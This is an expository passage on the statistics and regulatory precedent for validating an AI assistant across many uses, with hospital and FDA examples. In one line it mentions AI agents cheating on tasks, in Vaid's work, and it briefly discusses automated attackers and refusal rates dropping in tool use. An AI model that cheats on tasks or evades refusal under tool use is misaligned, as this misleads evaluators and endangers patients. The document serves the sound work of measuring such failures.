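Before using language models as simulated patients to avoid the cost of such a trial, a hospital would have to show that they make the same mistakes as its real patients. When Bean and colleagues tried this kind of simulation, the conversations did not predict the failures they found with people. A simulated patient may describe symptoms more completely than a frightened person does, or follow advice more readily.

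### Which claims carry over

Claims about what a model knows or can do carry over best from one use to another. Capability scores tend to agree across tests, and a well-supported claim that a model can't do something applies to every use, because no use can draw on an ability the model lacks. If the assistant can adjust a dose for a child's weight on one ward, it can probably do so on another, as long as the requests are similar. That it does so reliably when the request comes with long notes and other instructions is a separate claim.

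Evidence about refusal carries over between types of harmful request in the same format. It does not reliably carry over from chat to tool use, and it is weak evidence of truthfulness. Claims about how well people do with a system need evidence from people using it, even if the model does well alone. Exact failure rates carry over least reliably, because they can change greatly even when the models' ranking stays the same.

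Failures are somewhat more informative than successes. Kaur points out that a reproducible harmful output shows that the model can produce it, whereas a model with a rare harmful capability is almost as likely to pass a test as a model without one. If the hospital's assistant invents a missing weight in one department, staff should check for the same behaviour elsewhere, but they should not assume that it will appear at the same rate, or at all, because Vaid's agents often stopped cheating when the conversation changed.

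The hospital can also check directly whether evidence carries over by running a small test in each new setting. Ten harmful requests would almost certainly reveal a drop in refusals as large as Llama-3.1-8B's. About a hundred in each setting would usually reveal a drop like Gemma-4-12B's, from 93.5% to 78.0%. But a small test can't show that the failure rate for urgency advice is as low as the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000.

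## What it costs to validate every use separately

When evidence carries over poorly from one use to another, the cautious response is to test each use separately. The minimum number of trials this takes is easy to calculate, and the total grows quickly.

By the rule of three from the first section, a tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs this many independent trials without a failure:

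*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials with no failures.

That covers one kind of request. Suppose a developer's assistant does 50 tasks in 10 languages for 4 groups of users (patients, relatives, nurses and doctors) and comes in 3 set-ups (plain chat, chat with documents, and an agent with tools). Multiplying these gives 6,000 combinations:

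| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials per combination | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each combination, taken alone, fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 1.8 million |
| Each combination, taken alone, fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | 18 million |
| Each combination, taken alone, fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | 180 million |
| All 6,000 combinations fail less than 1 time in 1,000 | 11,690 | 70 million |

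The last row is larger than the second because it requires 95% confidence in all 6,000 claims together, not just in each one. If every combination failed slightly more than once in 1,000 requests, about 300 of the 6,000 would still pass by chance, with no failures in testing. The Bonferroni correction described earlier raises the number of trials per claim to ln(6,000/0.05)/*p*, or about 11.7/*p*. Because of the logarithm, this is only about four times as many as a single claim needs. The total is large mainly because the test is repeated 6,000 times.

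These counts also assume that no trial fails. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 requests is 100 times better than a claim of 1 in 1,000 requires, but it would still fail about 180 times in 18 million trials, and nearly 180 combinations would have at least one failure. The tester can instead allow one failure in about 4,700 trials for each combination, which supports the same claim. The tester has to set that allowance in advance, because testing until the result looks good invalidates the claim of 95% confidence.

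The price of a trial varies enormously. If a short dose question costs a tenth of a cent to run and grade, 18 million of them cost $18,000. If a clinician also spends a minute checking each answer, the checking takes 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Agents can be far more expensive to test than chatbots. Running a single task in some benchmarks costs hundreds of dollars, according to *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). At $100 a task, supporting one claim of 1 in 1,000 would cost $300,000, and supporting all 6,000 claims would cost $1.8 billion.

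Safety engineers faced this problem before AI. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of commercial aircraft, whose critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

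Aviation avoids this by examining how engineers designed and built the system. If that examination makes assessors 95% confident that no faults remain, a failure-free test can support a prediction covering about ten times the length of the test. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand a machine-learning model well enough to justify that confidence. They would catch the model's errors with simpler components around it, such as the pharmacy software with fixed maximum doses described earlier, because engineers can examine those in the traditional way.

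### Counting real uses

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the government counted 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. Supporting a claim of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of those 1,818 uses would take about 5.4 million trials without a failure, and more if each language or user group needed its own result. Many of the uses counted are narrow tools such as predictive models, so the count doesn't measure how many uses people have for general systems.

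Even this count is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also finds more than 3,600 uses in 2025, but at 41 agencies, and puts the increase at 69% instead of 105%. Agencies report their own uses, and some offices are unsure what to report and in how much detail. One agency might list a staff chatbot as a single use, while another lists drafting, translation and summarising separately. If each entry needed its own validation, the first agency would pay for one validation and the second for three, for the same product.

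A public assistant has no such inventory. Its developer can sort past conversations into categories and count them, but must decide how fine the categories should be, and that decision largely determines the cost of validation.

### Covering pairs and triples of conditions

Testers can reduce the work by testing fewer combinations of conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, observed that most software failures need only one or two conditions to trigger them. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when someone sets the power to high and the timer to 20 minutes. A tester who tries every pair of settings at least once will find that fault without trying every combination of all the settings.

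Covering every pair of values can take far fewer tests than covering every possible combination, because each test covers many pairs at once. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, but 180 well-chosen tests include every pair of values, and about 20,000 would include every set of four.

The evidence for this approach comes partly from a study of 15 years of recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 of which had enough detail to show what triggered the fault. Testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of those faults, and the most complex fault took a combination of four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. But testing pairs revealed only about half the bugs in some components of software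 that planned operations for a NASA spacecraft. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing all combinations of four to six conditions where very strong assurance is needed.

For the example general assistant, 500 combinations are enough to cover every pair of conditions. Each of the 50 tasks has to be tested in each of the 10 languages, and the tester can spread the user groups and set-ups over those 500 combinations so that all the other pairs appear too. Covering every triple takes 2,000 combinations. There are only four factors, so covering every set of four means testing all 6,000.

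The tester also has to run each chosen combination many times, because an assistant may fail on only one request in 500, while a faulty microwave fails every time someone enters the bad pair of settings. At 2,995 trials per combination, covering all pairs takes 1.5 million trials and covering all triples takes 6 million. The tester would then have direct evidence about the combinations tested, but would have to assume that the others contain no failure that takes more than two conditions to trigger, or more than three if the tests covered triples.

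That assumption is doubtful for AI models. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models questions about pictures, after degrading the picture, the wording of the question, or both. One model correctly answered "black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but answered "brown" when both changes were made. The study tested 40 single changes to each of 1,500 questions, and all 400 combinations of a changed picture with a changed question.

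For the two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that passed every test of a single change failed under at least one combination of changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so an average would not have shown how many questions were vulnerable. Wan and Wang then treated the kind and strength of each change as four factors and chose 25 tests that covered every pair of values. On average, sets of tests chosen this way found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, because the failures tended to depend on particular combinations of all four factors.

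Trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, again with 25 tests per question. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused other models to fail found about 80%. This suggests that testers could also reduce testing by using the failures of older models to decide where to look in a new one. Screening a new model this way would take 10,000 to 13,000 calls for 300 questions, but building the record from other models would first take 327,000 to 420,000 calls, so the method reduces the total number of calls only if testers use the record repeatedly. The four models are small, and larger ones may fail on fewer combinations.

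Checking which pairs of conditions a test set covers is still useful, even if it can't support a claim about every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a project with Virginia Tech to measure how well test conditions cover the conditions a system will meet, such as rain together with road markings and pedestrians for a self-driving car. A hospital could use such a measure to find that none of its Portuguese test cases concern children.

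### Letting combinations share information

If an assistant almost never fails in 9 languages, a tester may reasonably need less evidence about the tenth. A hierarchical statistical model makes this reasoning explicit. It gives each combination its own failure rate but assumes that all the rates come from a shared distribution, which the model estimates from the data. In a simple version of the approach that Luettgau and colleagues use,

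*y<sub>j</sub>* ~ Binomial(*n<sub>j</sub>*, *p<sub>j</sub>*), with ln(*p<sub>j</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)) ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*)

Here *y<sub>j</sub>* is the number of failures in *n<sub>j</sub>* trials of combination *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is its failure rate. On a logarithmic scale, the rates scatter around a common average *μ* with spread *σ*. The model pulls each combination's estimate towards this average, strongly if the spread is small and the combination has few trials, but barely at all if the spread is large or the combination has many trials.

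Luettgau and colleagues designed their method partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, which are common when every run is expensive. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares it with three other ways of measuring uncertainty. On a benchmark for agents, the method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of another method that accounts for grouped results. NIST found that similar statistical models gave narrower margins of error for 22 language models on three benchmarks, but they require additional assumptions about the data.

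The following example shows what those assumptions can do to a safety claim. Suppose failure rates across the 6,000 combinations average 1 in 2,500, with most below that figure and a long tail above it (specifically, an exponential distribution), and suppose the tester knows this. After *n* clean trials of one combination, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about

3 / (2,500 + *n*)

A tester who knows the distribution therefore needs only 500 clean trials, instead of 3,000, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. This reduces the total from 18 million trials to 3 million.

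In this example, about 490 of the 6,000 combinations fail more than once in 1,000 requests. Roughly half of them would get through 500 trials without a failure, so about 250 of the 5,000 combinations that passed would be unsafe. That is the 5% error rate the claim allows, but these are the combinations the tester most needs to find. Separate tests of 3,000 trials would pass only about 11 unsafe combinations, but they would also reject about half of the combinations that meet the limit, because a single chance failure is enough to fail the test.

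Pooling works badly when a combination differs from the rest for a reason the statistical model leaves out. If the assistant fails often on dialysis questions in Portuguese, good results elsewhere will make that combination look safer than it is. A tester can add factors such as language and set-up to the statistical model, but has to know which ones matter.

The distribution of success rates across tasks also matters. On a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually passed a given task every time or failed it every time, so they used a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. When results look like this, running one request 3,000 times reveals little more than running it a few times, so the tester needs many different requests.

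### Testing in proportion to risk

Giving advice on drug doses requires stronger evidence of safety than choosing the tone of a letter, because errors can do more harm. Suppose the developer groups its 6,000 combinations by how much harm a failure could do (the numbers are invented). It requires a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for the 300 most dangerous combinations, below 1 in 1,000 for the next 1,200, and below 1 in 100 for the other 4,500. The three groups need 9.0 million, 3.6 million and 1.3 million trials without a failure, or about 14 million in total. Holding every combination to the strictest standard would take 180 million.

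Almost two-thirds of the trials now go to a twentieth of the combinations, and a stricter limit for that group would quickly make the total impractical. Bloomfield and Rushby would change the kind of evidence as the risk rises. At modest levels of risk, the safety argument can rely largely on testing and experience in use. At higher levels, it has to rely more on analysis of the system and, where analysis is infeasible, as it often is for AI, on components that check the system while it runs.

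They also describe a way to spread the work of validation over time. Rare failures have few chances to occur when a system has few users in its first year, so its owner needs less evidence at first and can add a year of failure-free use to that evidence before expanding. The method requires good prior reasons to think the system has no serious faults, and it assumes that the future will resemble the past. A hospital whose vendor replaces the model every few months could not simply treat the old model's record as evidence for the new one.

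Testing in proportion to risk assumes that someone can judge the risk before running the tests. If a high-risk label brings extra work, that person also has a motive to decide that it doesn't apply. US agencies must report every "high-impact" AI use individually, according to *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House Office of Management and Budget. They also had a deadline to bring certain high-impact uses into line with minimum risk-management practices or stop them. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label. The agencies may have had good reasons for these changes.

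Honest judgements can also be wrong. Few people would have guessed that normal blood results could stop ChatGPT Health from showing its crisis line. A developer can guard against this by testing a small random sample of the combinations it considers safe and moving any that fail into a stricter group.

### Guarantees for groups and for individuals

Some statistical methods offer guarantees without assuming that uses resemble one another. Conformal prediction, for instance, turns a model's single answer into a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose the hospital has 999 past cases in which pharmacists established the right dose. It measures the assistant's error in each case, ranks the errors by size and takes the 900th smallest, say 4 milligrams. It then reports each new dose the assistant suggests as that dose plus or minus 4 milligrams.

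If new patients come from the same population as the old ones, a new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the range will contain the right dose at least 90% of the time, however good or bad the assistant is. But this is an average over patients. The range could be right 95% of the time for patients without kidney disease and never for the one in 20 who has it.

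Statisticians had already proved that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual, at least when patients differ in continuous ways such as weight or blood chemistry. No past case matches a new patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that people just like that patient need a very different dose. To keep its guarantee for every patient, a method would have to give ranges too wide to be useful.

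Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve. The ranges would have to be right 90% of the time for every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has named, but not for every individual. If the minimum size is 1% of patients, a crude way for the hospital to get this guarantee is to make its ranges right 99.9% of the time overall. Even if every miss fell in one group of that size, its ranges would still be right 90% of the time.

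This method uses the same arithmetic as the earlier limit on how badly a slice can do, and it makes the ranges much wider for everyone. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the data. The hospital can do better if it names a limited set of groups in advance and has enough cases from each. The theorem therefore allows a guarantee for Portuguese speakers or dialysis patients, but a guarantee for every group that anyone might later think of would require much wider ranges.

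Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Multicalibration* (2018), shows how far the list of named groups can grow. A predictor of failure is calibrated if, for example, about 1% of the requests it gives a 1% chance of failure do fail. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups, which may overlap. The parent asking in Portuguese about a child with kidney disease belongs to at least three such groups, and the predictor has to be calibrated in each.

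The procedure starts with any predictor and searches the list for a group whose predictions are clearly too high or too low. It corrects the predictions for that group and searches again. Each correction reduces the predictor's overall error by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds, however many groups are on the list.

The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. In the simpler problem of estimating every group's failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, a standard formula gives about 62,000 cases per group for 6,000 groups and about 96,000 per group for 6 million. A case counts towards every group it belongs to, so the tester doesn't have to collect separate data for each group.

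Small groups still require a lot of data, because a tester who samples requests at random has to collect about 100 for every one that comes from a group making up 1% of them. An error of one percentage point is also ten times the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000, so this amount of data could show that the system fails much more often for one group than for another, but not that it is safe enough for either.

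Even with enough data to reveal a badly predicted group, a tester can be unable to find it because the search is too hard. A computer can check 6,000 groups one by one, but 50 yes-or-no features define more than 10<sup>15</sup> groups if every feature has a definite value, and far more if some are left open. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a badly predicted group is in general as hard as a learning problem that, in many cases, has no known efficient solution.

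A multicalibrated predictor makes the assistant safer only if the hospital acts on its predictions, for example by sending requests with a high predicted risk to a nurse.

### What automated testing changes

AI systems can now write the test requests, run them and grade the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) names scale and consistency between models as strengths of automated evaluations. Wan and Wang collected and graded 2.6 million responses, more than the 1.5 million trials needed to cover all pairs in the example above. For short text requests with answers a computer can check, even 18 million trials may be affordable.

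This weakens some claims about the limits of testing. Kaur calculated that with a ceiling of 100,000 trials, no benchmark of ordinary prompts could provide useful evidence about harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000. A developer that can run 10 million trials can get evidence about harms roughly 100 times rarer. But the formula at the start of this section still applies, and the trials must still be independent, which 3,000 variants of 20 templates are not.

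Automatic graders make mistakes too, and at this scale even rare ones matter. If a grader wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, then 18 million trials would produce about 18,000 false alarms. Even if an assistant never failed, the grader would flag at least one of its answers in about 95% of the combinations. People would have to check the flagged answers, though this takes far less work than checking every answer. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 of the more doubtful recorded failures and upheld 57.

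Missed failures are harder to correct. If a grader overlooks a random tenth of them, a run with no recorded failures that seemed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 shows only that it is below 1 in 900, which is a small loss. But if the grader makes the same mistake about a drug as the assistant, it will approve every wrong answer that results, and more trials won't help. The developer can test the grader on answers that pharmacists have already marked, including some with errors that the assistant is likely to make.

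AI may help more by searching for failures than by adding trials. Suppose an automated attacker succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones (Kaur's illustrative figures). If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark of ordinary prompts would need about 4,400 responses, all harmless, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the attacker also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

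A tester therefore has to know how often the attacker succeeds against models already known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build models known to be unsafe but almost never publish the attacker's success rate against them. The tester also has to count 100 messages as one attempt if each is based on the last reply, because a second independent attempt has to start afresh.

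Cheap computation does little to help validate claims about people. In Bean and colleagues' trial, simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. A hospital that wants to show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 comes to harm after following the assistant's advice needs about 3,000 patients without a single such case for each combination it tests separately, more than twice as many people as took part in that trial.

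## What drug indications and device clearances have shown

For decades, medical regulators have had to decide how many uses one body of evidence can cover, often with data from only a few hundred patients. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, which is a stated condition in a stated group of patients, and authorises a device for an intended use. In some cases it has accepted evidence as covering a much wider range of uses, with mixed results.

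### Why a drug needs an indication

Whether the cancer drug vemurafenib is safe enough to take depends on the disease it is treating. The drug blocks a protein that a mutated form of the BRAF gene produces. Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, report that among patients who took it alone, 68% developed a rash, 56% fatigue and 40% joint pain. Someone with mild acne would not accept those side effects, but many people whose advanced melanoma carries the mutation would, because the drug substantially shrinks tumours in about half of such patients.

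An indication can be much narrower than a disease. The FDA slide deck *Approval of pembrolizumab for the treatment of MSI-H/dMMR cancers* gives the examples of pancreatic cancer that has not been treated and liver cancer that has already been treated with the drug sorafenib. Earlier treatment matters because a drug that works less well than the standard treatment may still be worth taking once the standard treatment has failed.

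Some evidence about a drug carries over from one use to another. Hyman and colleagues found that vemurafenib's side effects in other cancers resembled those in melanoma, though their groups were too small for a definitive comparison. A company that wants a second indication can therefore reuse much of what it knows about a drug's harms, but has to show the benefit again. US law also restricts some drugs, such as fentanyl, whatever doctors prescribe them for, because people can misuse them. These restrictions are the closest medical counterpart to testing a whole AI model for dangerous abilities.

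### Approval by tumour marker

On 23 May 2017 the FDA approved a cancer drug for the first time without regard to where in the body the tumour had started. Richard Pazdur (2017) announced the approval of the drug, pembrolizumab, in *Oncology News Burst from FDA*. The indication covered adults and children whose solid tumours shared a genetic marker. The tumours had to have spread or be impossible to remove, and to have grown despite earlier treatment, and the patients had to have no satisfactory alternative. Colorectal cancer had a separate condition about which drugs the patient had already tried.

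The marker shows that a tumour can't repair copying errors in its DNA. Such tumours accumulate mutations, some of which produce abnormal proteins that immune cells can recognise. Pembrolizumab helps the immune system attack these tumours. This can happen in cancers of the bowel, womb or pancreas, so doctors had reason to expect the drug to work in all three.

The FDA had much less direct evidence for each organ. *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies* reports data from 149 patients with 15 types of cancer, pooled from five trials. Tumours responded in 39.6% of patients, and 78% of those responses lasted at least six months. Ninety patients had colorectal cancer, which left 59 for the other 14 types, or about four each. If a drug shrinks none of four tumours, its true response rate could still be as high as 53%, so the FDA could not have judged most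 of these cancers one at a time.

In its slides, the FDA supports the wider indication with the biological explanation, the trial results and a long record of the drug's side effects in patients with other cancers. It also notes that the approval was limited to people without other options, who had less to lose if the drug did not work in their type of cancer. The FDA made the approval conditional on a study of more patients, including children, over a longer period. It still listed glioblastoma, a brain cancer, as an open question.

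The later data mostly supported the decision. *Understanding the Promise and Challenges of Tumor-Agnostic Therapy* (Myat, Thein and colleagues, 2026) reports that full approval was based on 504 patients with more than 30 types of cancer, of whom 33.3% responded. The rate was 48.5% for endometrial cancer and 18.2% for pancreatic cancer. A patient with pancreatic cancer who relied on the overall rate would have overestimated the chance of a response almost twofold, though the drug did work in some of these patients.

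### The same mutation in different organs

Vemurafenib shows how the same reasoning can fail. Hyman and colleagues gave it to people with cancers other than melanoma that carried the BRAF mutation. They used a basket trial, which enrols patients whose tumours share a marker and groups them by type of cancer. These were the results for the main groups:

| Cancer | Patients assessed | Responses | Response rate |
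|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans'-cell histiocytosis (two rare, related diseases) | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Bile duct cancer | 8 | 1 | 12% |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Colorectal cancer, with the drug cetuximab added | 26 | 1 | 4% |

If vemurafenib alone worked as often in colorectal cancer as it did in lung cancer, the chance of seeing no response in ten patients would be 0.58<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.4%. The lung cancer rate is uncertain, though, because it comes from only 19 people. If the true rate were 20%, at the bottom of its margin of error, that chance would be about 11%. But an earlier trial had also found too little effect in colorectal cancer, and laboratory work suggested that when the drug blocks BRAF in these tumours, another growth signal becomes active and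 compensates. Cetuximab blocks that signal. About half the patients who took both drugs had some tumour shrinkage, but only one had enough to count as a response.

Hyman and colleagues concluded that classification by mutation could not entirely replace classification by organ. The trial's average response rate would barely have shown this. *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (Lefkovits, McLean and colleagues, 2026) reports a final response rate of 32.6% among 172 patients, almost the same as pembrolizumab's 33.3%. Leaving out the ten colorectal patients, none of whom had responded in the 2015 results, would raise the rate only to about 35%.

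Myat and colleagues describe how the FDA later approved a pair of drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib, for tumours with the most common BRAF mutation in any organ except the colon and rectum, the known exception, rather than going back to one approval per organ. Results still vary among the cancers covered, with a median response of 1.8 months in bile duct cancers and as long as 30 months in another type. Lefkovits and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of BRAF drugs outside melanoma and found useful effects in many cancers, but the size of the effect depended on where the tumour originated. Only three of the studies were randomised, so the exact rates are uncertain.

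For general AI, the equivalent of a tumour marker would be a shared cause of good or bad behaviour. For example, if every dose calculation in a hospital passes through the same pharmacy software, that is a reason to expect the same accuracy on every ward. An unexplained correlation between two benchmarks is a weaker reason to expect similar behaviour. Even a good explanation needs testing in each main setting, because something else may offset the expected effect, as the second growth signal did in colorectal tumours. In the tool-use experiments described earlier, models still recognised harmful requests but refused far fewer of them than in chat.

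Basket trials can also do that testing with few patients. Hyman and colleagues planned for 7, 13 or 19 patients in each group, depending on early results, so that they could stop sooner where the drug failed. They put all the cancers they had not listed into one group, and gave a cancer its own group if enough patients with it enrolled. They excluded two cancers in which the mutation is common enough to justify a separate trial. An AI tester could similarly start with a few cases of each use and reserve large tests for the most common uses.

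But the trial's groups were designed only to distinguish a response rate of 15% from one of 45%. Tests this small could detect a use in which an AI system fails badly, but they could not confirm that its rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 1,000.

### When a general device clearance covers a specific use

The FDA reviews most of the devices it clears by comparing them with earlier ones. Under this procedure, called 510(k), a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A high-risk device instead needs premarket approval, which requires the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

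Companies often want to advertise a specific use of a device that the FDA has cleared for a general one. Senators complained in a 1997 report that the agency decided such requests inconsistently. The FDA responded with *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998), which ranks claims from general to specific. For a treatment device, the most general claim names a function, such as cutting. More specific claims name a type of tissue, then an organ, then a disease, and finally an effect on patient outcomes.

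The guidance explains the agency's decisions in nine cases, including these six:

| Cleared general use | Proposed specific use | Did the general clearance cover it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound images of soft tissue | Distinguishing small parts, such as tendons and nerves | Yes | No significant new risk |
| Ultrasound images of soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | No | A missed cancer could delay a biopsy |
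| Test for the bacterium *H. pylori* in people with ulcers | The same test in children | Yes | Much was known about the test at different ages |
| Test for a clotting factor in people who may lack it | Predicting strokes in people without symptoms | No | Little published evidence, and results could lead to invasive procedures |
| Laser for skin resurfacing | Removing wrinkles | Yes | Almost the same aim and measure of success |
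| Laser for cutting soft tissue | Reshaping the eye to correct short sight | No | Risk to vision, and a new measure of success |

A narrower use can need more evidence than the broad use that contains it. The general ultrasound clearance literally covered breast lesions, because they are soft tissue. But the original evidence was about whether the machine produced usable images, and the new claim was that doctors could rely on those images when deciding on a biopsy.

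The FDA's reviewers consider seven factors, among them new risks, the number of people affected, existing medical knowledge and whether the old measure of success still applies, but they don't combine these into a score. According to the guidance, the vast majority of specific uses are found equivalent to the general one, and its examples include some of the relatively few refusals. A general claim can even cover a disease that was unknown when the claim was written. The agency let condom makers rely on their general claim about sexually transmitted diseases when they added HIV, because condoms block HIV in the same way as the other diseases and the benefit to public health was potentially enormous.

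The hospital could use these factors to decide when its assistant needs a new test. If the hospital has good evidence that the assistant summarises patient records accurately, it might need only a small check before using the assistant for summaries in a cardiology clinic. Using the same summaries to decide which patients can go home is closer to the breast ultrasound case. Doctors can measure a summary's accuracy by counting missing facts, but that count doesn't show how many patients the hospital would discharge too early.

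### Eleven findings from one foundation model

In January 2026 the FDA cleared a product from Aidoc that looks for 11 urgent problems on CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis (FDA, 2026). Aidoc adapted a single foundation model to find all 11, but tested it on each problem separately. Each test used 280 scans, about half of which showed the problem. The scans came from six US sites, and three senior radiologists established the right answers.

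Every finding had to meet the same goals on its own. Aidoc required a score above 0.95 on the ranking scale described earlier for X-ray models. It also required at least 80% for both sensitivity, the share of scans with the problem that the product flags, and specificity, the share of scans without it that the product leaves alone. All 11 findings passed:

| Finding | Scans with the finding | Sensitivity | 95% margin of error |
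|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 140 | 99.3% | 96.1–100% |
| Diverticulitis | 146 | 98.6% | 95.1–99.8% |
| Liver injury | 140 | 98.6% | 94.9–99.8% |
| Kidney injury | 140 | 98.6% | 94.9–99.8% |
| Appendicitis | 141 | 97.9% | 93.9–99.6% |
| Large bowel obstruction | 145 | 97.9% | 94.1–99.6% |
| Intestinal ischaemia or gas in the bowel wall | 146 | 96.6% | 92.2–98.9% |
| Pelvic fracture | 143 | 96.5% | 92.0–98.9% |
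| Small bowel obstruction | 154 | 95.5% | 90.9–98.2% |
| Abscess | 139 | 95.0% | 89.9–98.0% |
| Obstructing kidney stone | 150 | 94.0% | 88.9–97.2% |

The mean sensitivity is 97%, and no finding is far below it. The product missed kidney stones about eight times as often as spleen injuries, but this gap could be partly due to chance. If the product were equally sensitive to all 11 findings, results would vary this much in roughly one study in nine. Reporting only the mean would have hidden little here, but Aidoc had to test each finding to establish that.

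The separate tests also let Aidoc choose four alternative settings for each finding. For abscesses, the default setting catches 95.0% of cases and wrongly flags 4.3% of scans without an abscess. The most sensitive setting catches 99.3% of cases but wrongly flags 12.8% of scans without an abscess.

Aidoc filled eleven test sets of 280 scans with only 1,769 different scans, rather than 3,080, because many served in more than one set. For instance, a scan that shows appendicitis but no fracture can be a positive case for appendicitis and a negative case for fracture. Each additional finding still needs about 140 positive cases. A product with 200 findings would need about 28,000 positive scans, or somewhat fewer if many scans showed several problems. For a rare disease, it might be impossible to collect 140.

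Each result is still an average over different patients and machines. Aidoc's public summary lists how many scans came from each manufacturer's scanners but doesn't give accuracy by manufacturer. It also doesn't separate scans made with and without contrast dye, although the product may analyse both.

With about 140 positive cases, even a perfect result would be consistent with a true miss rate of 2%. This is tolerable because the product alerts radiologists to urgent scans, and they still read every scan. A patient whose appendicitis it misses waits for the usual reading, perhaps a little longer if flagged scans go first. The same results would be poor evidence for software that decided which scans radiologists could skip.

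Aidoc compared the new device with its own earlier product for detecting tears in the aorta, which it had also adapted from a foundation model. The shared intended use and similar technology supported the claim of equivalence. Aidoc did not treat accuracy on the aorta as evidence of accuracy on the appendix.

### UpDoc's fixed dosing rules

UpDoc, an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, was cleared in a different way. According to the FDA (2025) clearance letter and the attached company summary, a doctor first sets the patient's starting dose, maximum dose, target blood sugar and rules for adjustment. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals and symptoms by typing them in or talking to a conversational agent. Separate software then applies the doctor's rules deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

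The app can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the doctor sets a different limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc performed no clinical testing. It compared the app with an earlier insulin calculator called d-Nav, tested the software and its security, and had patients and clinicians try out the critical tasks.

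UpDoc announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared medical software with language models that interact with patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. But the term "language model" does not appear in the company's summary or in the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. A spokesperson for the US health department later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI.

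The two statements may be based on different definitions. In 2024 the agency counted a device as generative only if generative AI was integral to its output or function, and it may not consider a conversational layer on top of fixed dosing rules integral. The public documents do not show whether this explains the difference.

The fixed rules prevent the language model from inventing a dose, but the model could still record a reading wrongly. If a patient says "215" and the model records "250", the software will calculate a dose for the wrong number. The decision summary gives no error rate for readings that patients enter by voice or chat. Keeping the model out of the calculation greatly reduces what the company has to test, but the accuracy of these entries is one of the most important things left to measure.

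### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA also approved a predetermined change control plan for UpDoc. A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, but it can make the changes covered by such a plan without one. UpDoc's plan covers changes to default settings, new brands of insulin, additional dosing features, interface improvements and new ways of entering data.

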